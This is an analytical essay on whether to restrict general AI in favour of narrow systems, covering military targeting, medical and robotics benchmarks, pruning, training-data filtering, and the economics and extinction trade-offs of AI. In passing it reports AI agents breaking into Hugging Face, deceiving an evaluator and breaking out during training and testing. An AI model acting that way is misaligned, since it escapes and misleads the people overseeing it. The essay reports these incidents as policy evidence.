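In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army knew about 10% of the results were wrong, and that staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' figures are right, a program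 that only rated people marked up to about 3,700 of them wrongly.

Narrow systems can also become more dangerous when they are combined. A developer with ten narrow tools can test each one, but there are 1,013 ways to choose two or more of them, even ignoring the order in which they run. The chairs at the 2023 summit had a similar worry about advanced models that connect to other systems, since so many combinations are possible that the results are hard to anticipate before release.

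Suppose an army links three programs. One finds vehicles in drone footage, one estimates which vehicles carry fighters, and one sends a drone to attack. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time. If nobody has to approve the attack, the army has an autonomous weapon, although the team behind each program may have thought it was building something more modest. The chain cannot take on new jobs, such as drafting a contract, so it is not general in the ordinary sense. But like a general system, it can fail in ways that tests of the separate parts would miss.

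A different problem arises when a general model operates narrow tools. The UK government mentions this possibility in its scope document, and it matters most for specialised science. A biological design tool is hard for a beginner to use, but a language model could choose the settings and explain the results. This is one of the better arguments for restricting general models, because doing so would also make some dangerous narrow tools harder for beginners to use, although it wouldn't stop experts who already know how to use them.

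### Is a narrow system's danger easier to foresee?

Supporters of restriction can accept that narrow systems are sometimes dangerous but argue that their dangers are easier to foresee. Before anyone trains a toxin-design program, a regulator knows that the danger is from toxins. With a general model, the regulator has to consider toxins, computer security, fraud and whatever else users might think of.

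The reply is right in principle about mistakes in the intended use, and Relins and Birks explain why. But they also concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. One of the studies they cite, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The task was clear enough that any of the companies could have measured these error rates before selling its product. The companies either did not measure them or did not fix what they found, and outside researchers made the problem public.

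Misuse is also foreseeable only if somebody looks for it. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had worked on drug discovery for years, but they considered how others might misuse their work only after a conference invited them to, and wrote that they had been naive. In the Lavender case, if the officers' account is accurate, the army knew the program's error rate and used the program anyway, so the problem was not a lack of foresight.

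The argument that regulators can keep pace with narrow systems may also weaken. Relins and Birks base it on the cost and expertise needed to build such systems, but general-purpose models now write much of the code that used to take specialists months. If building a narrow system becomes nearly as cheap as writing a prompt, regulators will have far more systems to check. The need for labelled data will probably still slow development in policing and medicine, but less so in fields with large public datasets.

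The remaining part of the reply is a good reason to check narrow and general systems differently, but not to exempt narrow ones. For narrow systems, a regulator can write a fairly short list of dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, toxins and the selection of military targets, and require approval before anyone trains a system for them. That list would not be enough for a language model, because its developer may not learn that it can help with one of those subjects until they test the finished model or hear from a user after its release.

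## The capability argument: what narrow systems can and cannot do

A government that restricts general systems gives up whatever only general systems can do. Supporters of restriction often argue that this loss would be small. Aguirre's case for Tool AI depends partly on the claim that people could get most of what they want from AI without combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

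The claim holds up best in fields where inputs and outputs have a fixed form and years of records show which answers were right, and worst where the task starts with an open question in ordinary language.

### Proteins and weather

Protein structure is probably the best case for the claim. AlphaFold won the 2020 contest with about a third of the next best method's median error. The newer systems built to outperform it, such as ESMFold2 and the drug-design system from Isomorphic Labs, are also specialised. A general language model can run these programs, but it learns mostly from text, so it gets little training in placing thousands of atoms to within a fraction of an atom's width.

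In weather forecasting, a narrow system has also outperformed an established method on most measures. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast in *Science*, a program trained on 39 years of weather records. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago to predict the next six hours, then repeats the process with its own predictions until it reaches ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip.

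By the start of 2026, specialised AI was part of daily weather forecasting. The European Centre had put its own AI model into operation in February 2025, alongside its conventional one. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December with a version of GraphCast that it had trained further on its own data. The agency reported that the new model needed 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional one to produce a 16-day forecast, but was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones, a serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

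These AI forecasting programs still need conventional physics-based models. Such a model produced much of the 39-year record by filling the gaps between observations, and an AI forecast starts from a similar reconstruction of today's atmosphere. A weather office could therefore do without general AI much more easily than without physics-based models.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, specialised systems led only briefly. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two of them on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, while AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them.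 Students get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, just enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. The seven extra points are weak evidence on their own because the problems change every year. It matters more that the models no longer needed translators, since working out how to state a problem formally is part of doing mathematics.

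The two years' results do not cleanly separate specialised from general AI. AlphaProof, the specialised system, depended on a general Gemini model to translate the millions of problems it practised on into Lean. Google's 2025 model was general, but Google had given it extra training on mathematical proofs.

By November 2026 general models had progressed from contests to research. To convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check, Claude Fable 5.2 had to read research mathematics and write a great deal of code. An ordinary narrow program does the checking, so mathematicians can trust the result without trusting the model. A country without general models could still run the checking program, but it would have far fewer proofs in a form the program could check.

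### Medicine

Some medical tasks resemble protein prediction. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI program that reads mammograms. In results published in 2025, radiologists who used the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial is much better evidence than a test score because its results come from real patients.

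Doctors also ask about treatments, side effects and puzzling symptoms, and the two most prominent comparisons of AI answers to such questions contradict each other. Both include OpenEvidence, a language model that is trained on medical literature and gives doctors answers with references.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than specialised medical tools. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. The team gave 500 questions from two standard medical tests to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a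 reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design, including that general models may have seen the test answers during training. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Another 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of anonymous answers on five criteria. For each system, the team subtracted the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about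 −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's lead was widest on source quality, at +39.

A 25-point lead can still include many ties. Physicians who compared OpenEvidence directly with Claude rated OpenEvidence more accurate 38% of the time, so in most cases they saw no difference or preferred Claude.

Each study took its real questions from a product on the side that won in that study. Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenEvidence, and they report that the earlier team's came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may well ask the two products different questions, but that cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a public set of medical questions. The first study used AI models to grade the HealthBench answers, while the second used physicians, who gave OpenEvidence a smaller lead of 14 points on accuracy.

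Both studies raise concerns about conflicts of interest. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence complained that the first team had asked for access to its system for a competing in-house tool, and had published after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required. In the second study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. The product's lead was smaller among physicians who did not already use it, but it remained.

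OpenEvidence's win gives only limited support to the case for narrow AI. OpenEvidence is a language model that answers questions on any medical subject, which makes it much broader than a mammogram reader. The general models also received little instruction beyond each question, so the study mostly shows how much a company can gain by tailoring a language model to one profession.

In tests of medical *models*, as opposed to finished products, general-purpose models have tended to do better than specialised ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general-purpose models consistently beat the medical ones, though the medical ones did well for their size. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found much the same on questions about HIV care, with the exception of one medical model, MedGemma. It suggests that heavy training on medical texts can reduce the flexibility with language that a model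 needs for ambiguous cases. Patients and their notes often use less formal language than medical literature does.

Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT thinks there is not enough evidence that any of these question-answering systems improves patients' health. If she is right, a health ministry has better grounds for buying the mammogram reader than either kind of chatbot.

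### Robots

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a 96% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on car production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the system as a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and produces movements. Two weeks later, in the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI. The two figures may not be directly comparable.

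| | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A real Apollo 2 humanoid | A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid |
| Work | Picking metal brackets from bins and sorting them for the line | Ten household and light industrial tasks |
| Preparation | A few weeks of further training | Five practice episodes per task |
| Scored attempts | Not disclosed | 100 |
| Success rate | 96% | 61% |

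The two rates cannot be compared because the tasks, training and conditions all differed. The car factory needed one job done repeatedly, and the developers had time to train the robot for it. According to 科创板日报, a Chinese financial newspaper, the head of the robot's manufacturer said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. The language model was tested with a new room, new lighting and new details in every scored episode, and it could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

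凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts the robot made. The number of attempts also matters because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

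The ten-task average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart in all ten attempts, so someone who cited only that task, the one most like factory work, could claim that the language model had beaten the specialised one by 100% to 96%. But Artificial Analysis found that no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and that all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

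Neither Gemini Robotics 2.5 nor the Gemini model that worked with it in the factory is narrow in the way AlphaFold is. Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. In the factory, it moved the robot's arms and hands while the other model kept track of the workflow.

A fairer comparison puts both kinds of system through the same tests. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) and ranks language models first and second, above every model built specifically for robots. But on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model use. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports another test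 on real robots. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed machine through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in that test to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others.

It is unclear how much of this progress comes from breadth. Playground found that the newest language models are much better with robots than their coding skill would predict, and suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots. Anthropic's researchers also found that the way a model connects to the robot makes a large difference. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In that arrangement, the general system decides what to do and the narrow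 controller keeps the robot upright.

### Why breadth can help with a single task

A model trained on many subjects can be better at medicine or robotics than a narrow one, partly because tasks share skills. A model that answers HIV questions has to understand negation, follow a long history and notice when two statements conflict, and it can learn these skills from text unrelated to HIV. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere compared language models trained with and without computer code. Adding code improved results on tests of reasoning in ordinary language, which contained no programming, by up to 8.2%.

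Another reason is that some tasks are built out of simpler ones, and a system that is never trained on the simpler ones may make no progress on the larger task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives an artificial example. A small neural network receives a string of 64 random ones and zeros, plus four switches that each stand for four positions in the string. If one switch is on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones at that switch's four positions is odd or even. If all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 positions together. The network has to learn which positions matter during training.

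There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. The researchers trained 40 networks only on the 16-position task, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the 16-position task and the four four-position tasks. Of these, 27 learned the 16-position task, typically within 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of their examples were of that task. This is probably because a network can find the four smaller answers first and then combine them, since the total is odd exactly when an odd number of those answers are odd.

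Michaud and colleagues call this extreme case "fairly contrived". They do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks, and they point out that a self-driving car does not have to be trained on a large body of text first. GraphCast also learned to forecast from weather records alone. The experiment shows that a narrow task can require broader training, but not that any particular useful task does.

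The researchers end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or whether its abilities all come from one general way of thinking. If the skills are separate, engineers should be able to extract the ones they want. Otherwise, a narrow system as strong as the best general ones could be hard to build. The results in proteins and weather fit the first view, at least for those fields, while developments in mathematics fit the second somewhat better.

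### Making narrow models from general ones

Even if a narrow skill needs broad training, the finished product may not need to stay broad. Michaud and colleagues tried to cut general networks down to a single task and compared three methods. One was to train a small network from scratch on the narrow task. Another was distillation from a larger network. The third was pruning, in which engineers remove parts of the large network and keep the rest. To decide what to remove, they gave each neuron a score:

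score = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

They measured the error only on the narrow task, removed the neurons with the lowest scores, and trained what was left a little longer on that task. They also tried adding a penalty during training that pushes whole groups of connections towards zero, which makes a network easier to prune.

In one test, the general network recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the aim was to produce a much smaller network that recognised even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning met this target with less data and fewer neurons than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning met it consistently when the hidden layers had fewer than 25 neurons.

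In a larger test, the narrow task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and used the larger Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher for distillation. Pruning again performed better, by a wide margin for a given network size and amount of data. The result is tentative because the researchers did not carefully tune the training of each network.

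The comparison also leaves out the cost of the general model. Suppose the general model costs $100 million, a tool pruned from it costs $100,000, and an equally good tool built from scratch costs $1 million. Each pruned tool then saves $900,000, so the general model pays for itself only after 112 tools. But for someone who can download an open-weight model, somebody else has already paid that first cost.

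Pruning can make a network smaller without making it narrower. When the researchers pruned a toy network to keep one skill and remove another, a little extra training often brought back some of the unwanted skill. The penalty on groups of connections solved this in the toy network, but they did not test whether the pruned digit and Python models had lost their other skills. They also found that removing random parts of the language model worked about as well as removing the lowest-scoring parts, once the pruned model had trained for a while. That would be surprising if the model stored its knowledge of Python and chemistry in separate places.

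Leftover skills hardly matter for efficiency, since a small model built for Python programming takes no more compute to run if it retains some knowledge of chemistry. They do make it harder for a regulator to certify the model as narrow, because the regulator would have to test for skills the developer meant to remove and for skills that someone could restore with a little training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

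An intermediate option is to train a general model but keep selected dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Before training, the developer filters out documents on, for example, the methods that matter for biological weapons. The model can still write contracts and debug programs.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering dual-use biology text out of the training data lowered the models' scores on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats but left their general abilities unaffected. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because a model that has only been trained to refuse will often stop refusing after much less extra training.

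But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its developer had removed from the training data. The study also measured answers to test questions rather than whether a person could make a weapon. Its models were small, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology that remain, although better filtering might also help more as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger models.

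Specialised biology models raise the same issue, and their developers already filter their training data. The open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* treats it as an open question whether the encouraging results of filtering in language models carry over to biology models.

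Filtering may also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers and other legitimate users need. A developer who wants to serve them has to train a second model or use another method that produces two versions, one of them for trusted users.

Filtering training data also addresses only one of the dangers of generality. A developer has to name a subject before filtering it, so the method suits a known list such as pathogens and toxins. It does much less to control a model's goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used computer security skills. A developer could try to filter those out, but the model would then lose much of its usefulness to people who defend computers. The agents' willingness to deceive an evaluator did not come from a set of documents that a developer could have deleted.

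### What a ban on training would remove

These results matter for what a state chooses to prohibit, because a ban on *training* general models affects narrow tools differently than a limit on *deploying* them does.

Llama 3.2 1B, the model in the Python test, shows why. Meta made it by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then training the pruned model with the help of the 8B model and a larger one. By the formula for training compute, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens). If a state had banned training general models above 10²³ FLOP, Meta could not have legally trained the 8B model or derived the smaller one from it, even though nobody objects to a small Python model. Meta could have trained a small model from scratch, but this would have required more data or produced a worse model. For a task like the 16-position puzzle, it might have failed altogether.

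Under a limit on deployment, a licensed laboratory could still train the general model, keep it in-house and release only the narrow tools made from it. The difference between the two policies would matter little to a weather office, but it would probably matter a lot to a hospital that wanted a small model for its own notes, or a factory that wanted a robot controller with some understanding of spoken instructions.

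However, a limit on deployment does nothing about dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still training and testing them. A general model kept in-house is also worth stealing, and the laboratory may be tempted to use it for work that nobody else is allowed to do with it. A government that fears loss of control during development more than misuse by customers therefore has a reason to choose the ban, but it should count the lost tools as a drawback.

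A ban starting today would take some years to have its full effect, because developers could keep pruning and adapting the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The loss would grow as those models aged. A hospital's note-reading tool in 2030 would still be based on a general model from 2026, while a country without the ban could build its tools from newer models.

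## The economic argument: growth, concentration and the price of restriction

A country that banned training general models would lose both the small tools that developers derive from them and whatever the models themselves add to the economy. Supporters of general systems expect that contribution to be large, while supporters of narrow ones think a country could get much of it more cheaply and with less harm to its workers.

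### One model for many small jobs

The developer of a leading general model pays the high development cost once and can then sell the model for thousands of uses, while the developer of a narrow tool has to recover its cost from one use. Demand for reading mammograms is large enough to cover the cost of a dedicated program, but demand for most office tasks is not.

Suppose a port authority receives complaints in five languages, and sorting them faster would save it $5,000 a year. A dedicated program that cost $200,000 would take 40 years to pay for itself. A general model the authority already rents could do the job after someone spent an afternoon writing instructions. If an economy had 100,000 tasks of this size, automating them would save $500 million a year, and a state that allowed only narrow systems would forgo almost all of it.

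Cheaper programming weakens this argument a little. If the dedicated program cost $2,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But programs are getting cheaper to write in large part because of general models, so a country that restricted them would lose this saving too, unless a narrow coding model did the work nearly as well.

The bigger hope is that general models will speed up research. A one-off gain of 5% leaves an economy 5% larger, with no further effect. Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.5% makes it about 5% larger after ten years and 28% larger after fifty. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) calls a technology that could do this an "Invention of a Method of Invention". Its examples of what AI has already done for science include AlphaFold, a narrow system, so the hope does not depend on general models alone.

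### Why the gains come late

Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) say such technologies are widely adopted and prompt many further innovations, including new goods and new ways to organise a business. They contrast them with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still buying their first bulbs.

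The gains arrive late mainly because the further innovations take time. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. In the United States this took until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

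Reorganising also lowers measured productivity at first. A firm that pays its staff to redesign their work has higher costs immediately, while the new way of working does not count as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and the later recovery a productivity J-curve. DeLong adds in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that some gains may never appear in GDP. If Amazon's customers can search by describing what they want, they benefit, but the national accounts may record only the cost of running the service.

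All of this applies to narrow AI as well. When economists call AI a general-purpose technology, they mean AI as a whole, and many narrow tools built with similar methods could make up such a technology, just as many kinds of electric motor did. Narrow tools can also be slow to pay off. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers got little from it for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

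### The economic case for narrow systems

The simplest argument for narrow systems is that they cost less, which matters most to governments like India's that are short of chips, power and money. But this argument applies more to building models than to renting them, because a country that rents a foreign general model pays only a small part of the cost of developing it.

Supporters also want to keep the economic value in the country. If a domestic supplier charges $6 million for work that a foreign model would do for $2 million, the country has kept its money but has $4 million less to spend on something else. The extra $4 million can still be worth paying if the foreign supplier might later double its price or withdraw the service. It is then insurance for security of supply, and the government should ask whether a downloaded open model would provide the same insurance for less.

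The argument about concentration is stronger. General models are very expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and the market for such a product tends to end up with a few large sellers. Companies that build on a general model also depend on a supplier that may start competing with them. More firms can afford to make a narrow system, such as a leak detector or a crop-disease tool. But a narrow market can have a dominant seller too, and developers of narrow AI often buy their chips from Nvidia, as developers of general models do. Open-weight models also reduce the large sellers' control of the market for general AI.

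Narrow systems can displace workers when the one task they do is most of someone's job. Even a machine as narrow as a welding robot displaces people who mainly welded. In a study of American local labour markets published in 2020, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Narrow systems might still displace fewer workers than general ones, because a tool that does one task leaves the rest of the job to a person, but the evidence from robots is a reason not to rely on this.

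### Acemoglu on the direction of AI

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks people debating AI focus too much on how fast it advances and too little on what developers design it to do. Developers can build tools that replace workers' skills or tools that make those skills more valuable.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the choice with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One is a hard hat with cameras and sensors that tells an untrained person which screw to turn. The other uses a trained mechanic's photographs, readings and notes to suggest tests, fills in the paperwork and sets practice problems. Both might keep the aircraft flying, but only the second gives people a reason to become mechanics. The paper divides technological change into five kinds and describes only one, the creation of new tasks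 that need new expertise, as unambiguously good for workers.

The three economists give several reasons why companies neglect such tools. A manager may choose automation even if it lowers total output, because staff who are easier to replace have less power to bargain for higher pay. The leading AI developers already know how to sell automation software. Computer scientists, in the economists' view, treat AGI as the highest goal of their field, which directs talent towards machines that would replace most of what workers do. The economists' nine policy suggestions include public investment in AI for health and education, changes to the tax code, stronger competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise.

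This is not quite an argument for narrow AI. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". One of their real examples, an assistant for cleaners with disabilities, runs on a large language model. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers, which they do not consider pro-worker. A government that took their advice would consider how a tool affects the people using it, and might well subsidise a general model while discouraging a narrow program that tracks warehouse staff.

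Karthik Tadepalli objects to the category of pro-worker AI in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026), arguing that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. If software halves the number of translators needed per page, and customers respond to the lower price by ordering three times as many pages, employment in translation rises by half. If they order the same number of pages as before, the same software cuts employment by half.

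Tadepalli is right that nobody can read a tool's effect on employment from its design. The objection is weaker against the aircraft example, because the three economists care about the value of expertise, and a tool that lets untrained people do the work will usually lower the premium for training even if the airline hires more of them. Joshua Gans, another economist, complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper does not make clear what pro-worker AI is. The paper's example of a search tool for patent examiners supports his complaint. The three economists tentatively call the tool pro-worker, but add that it may merely save labour if examiners only do their old tasks faster. An official deciding on a subsidy before the tool was in use could not apply such a test.

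Acemoglu has since moved closer to restriction. According to Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu wants to confine the *use* of AI to safe domains and treat it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would have prevented most current uses of AI and would leave experiments to a few approved organisations. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, as societies do with people's faults. His point about experiments is good, since nobody at a ministry would have thought of the port authority's complaints. His comparison with people is weaker, because thousands of companies may be running the same faulty model, while a dishonest clerk can work in only one office at a time.

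### Hours, firms and national statistics

Evidence on productivity comes from three levels, and a large gain at one of them need not appear at the next.

The scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) gives the sample as 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Seven hours is about a sixth of a 42-hour week. But the scientists estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Google employs many of the study's authors and sells the products it covers.

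The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which helps to explain why saving time may not lead to more discoveries. A project with ten months of reading, coding and writing and fourteen months of laboratory work would take 19 months instead of 24 if AI halved the desk work. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the laboratory work would still take 14 months.

Codreanu and colleagues compared 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models with an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Scientists used the general models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and the specialised ones for predictions, data generation and classification, with little overlap. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which uses OpenAI's own data, reports a consistent pattern: reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's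 research messages to ChatGPT. If the two kinds of AI are complements, as Codreanu and colleagues conclude, a laboratory that lost its general models would get less out of its specialised ones. However, this division of labour arose when scientists could use both kinds, so it does not show how they would adapt if they could not.

Results at the firm level are much weaker. According to 虎嗅网, Acemoglu cites several studies that found no marked rise in productivity among firms that adopted AI. Two well-known studies come close to this finding. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant effect on pay or hours worked. In early 2026 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.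 About 70% of firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents at a single firm, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a larger effect. An AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%. The assistant was a narrow product built on a general model, much like the parcel assistant discussed earlier, so supporters of either kind of AI can cite the result. The Danish study covers general chatbots, but its data come from 2023 and 2024, before the release of most of the AI agents that now work for hours unsupervised. The executives' answers covered all kinds of AI together. None of the three studies compared a firm that had general models with a similar firm that had only narrow ones.

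National statistics are the least informative evidence on AI's economic effects. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* In July 2026 Acemoglu wrote that AI had yet to show up in the productivity figures, but his own forecast implies that it would be hard to see there anyway. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect (about 4.6%) by the average saving on each (about 14.4%). The result is a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Even if productivity jumped visibly, economists could not tell from these figures whether chatbots, weather models or warehouse robots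 had caused it.

The calculation depends heavily on the share of tasks. At 20% instead of 4.6%, with the same saving, the gain is 2.9%. Acemoglu based the share on what people expected of the models of 2023. Agents have since taken on far longer tasks, so 4.6% now looks low, although Acemoglu still held to about 5% in the summer of 2026. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the paper, objects that the paper excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. If they came in years 10 to 15, the forecast would be accurate but misleading. Supporters of general AI expect the largest gains to come from research, so the forecast leaves out much of what they are arguing about.

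In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu says that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. This matters more for the choice between general and narrow AI than the forecast does. If he is right on both counts, a country that restricts general systems gives up little for now. If AGI is near, it gives up a great deal, but it also avoids the systems that most worry people who fear loss of control.

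### Jones: growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, turns that choice into a calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone richer and carries some chance of killing everyone. The model has six quantities:

- *g* is the growth in consumption for each year of use, which Jones sets at 10%.
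- *δ* is the chance of extinction for each year of use, first set at 1%.
- *T* is the number of years of use, which society chooses.
- *c* is consumption per person, with today's level as 1.
- *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American today it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.
- *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

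Society should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v(c) < g

At the start, life has a value of 6 relative to consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it in another year of use is an expected loss of 6%. That year also brings a gain of 10%, so society goes ahead. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Society should stop when that value, v(c), reaches 10, which is the 10% gain (g) divided by the 1% risk (δ).

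If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v(c) = 6 + ln c. For v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, ln c has to reach 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and v(c) = 7c − 1. Consumption then has to rise by 57% for v(c) to reach 10, which takes four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

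The answer is just as sensitive to δ. At 2% a year, the first year's loss is 12% and its gain is 10%, so society should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", and no data could narrow them down enough to distinguish 1% from 2% easily. A poorer society also has a lower v(c), so it should accept more risk for the same growth. This complicates any international agreement, since extinction would not be confined to the countries that accepted the risk.

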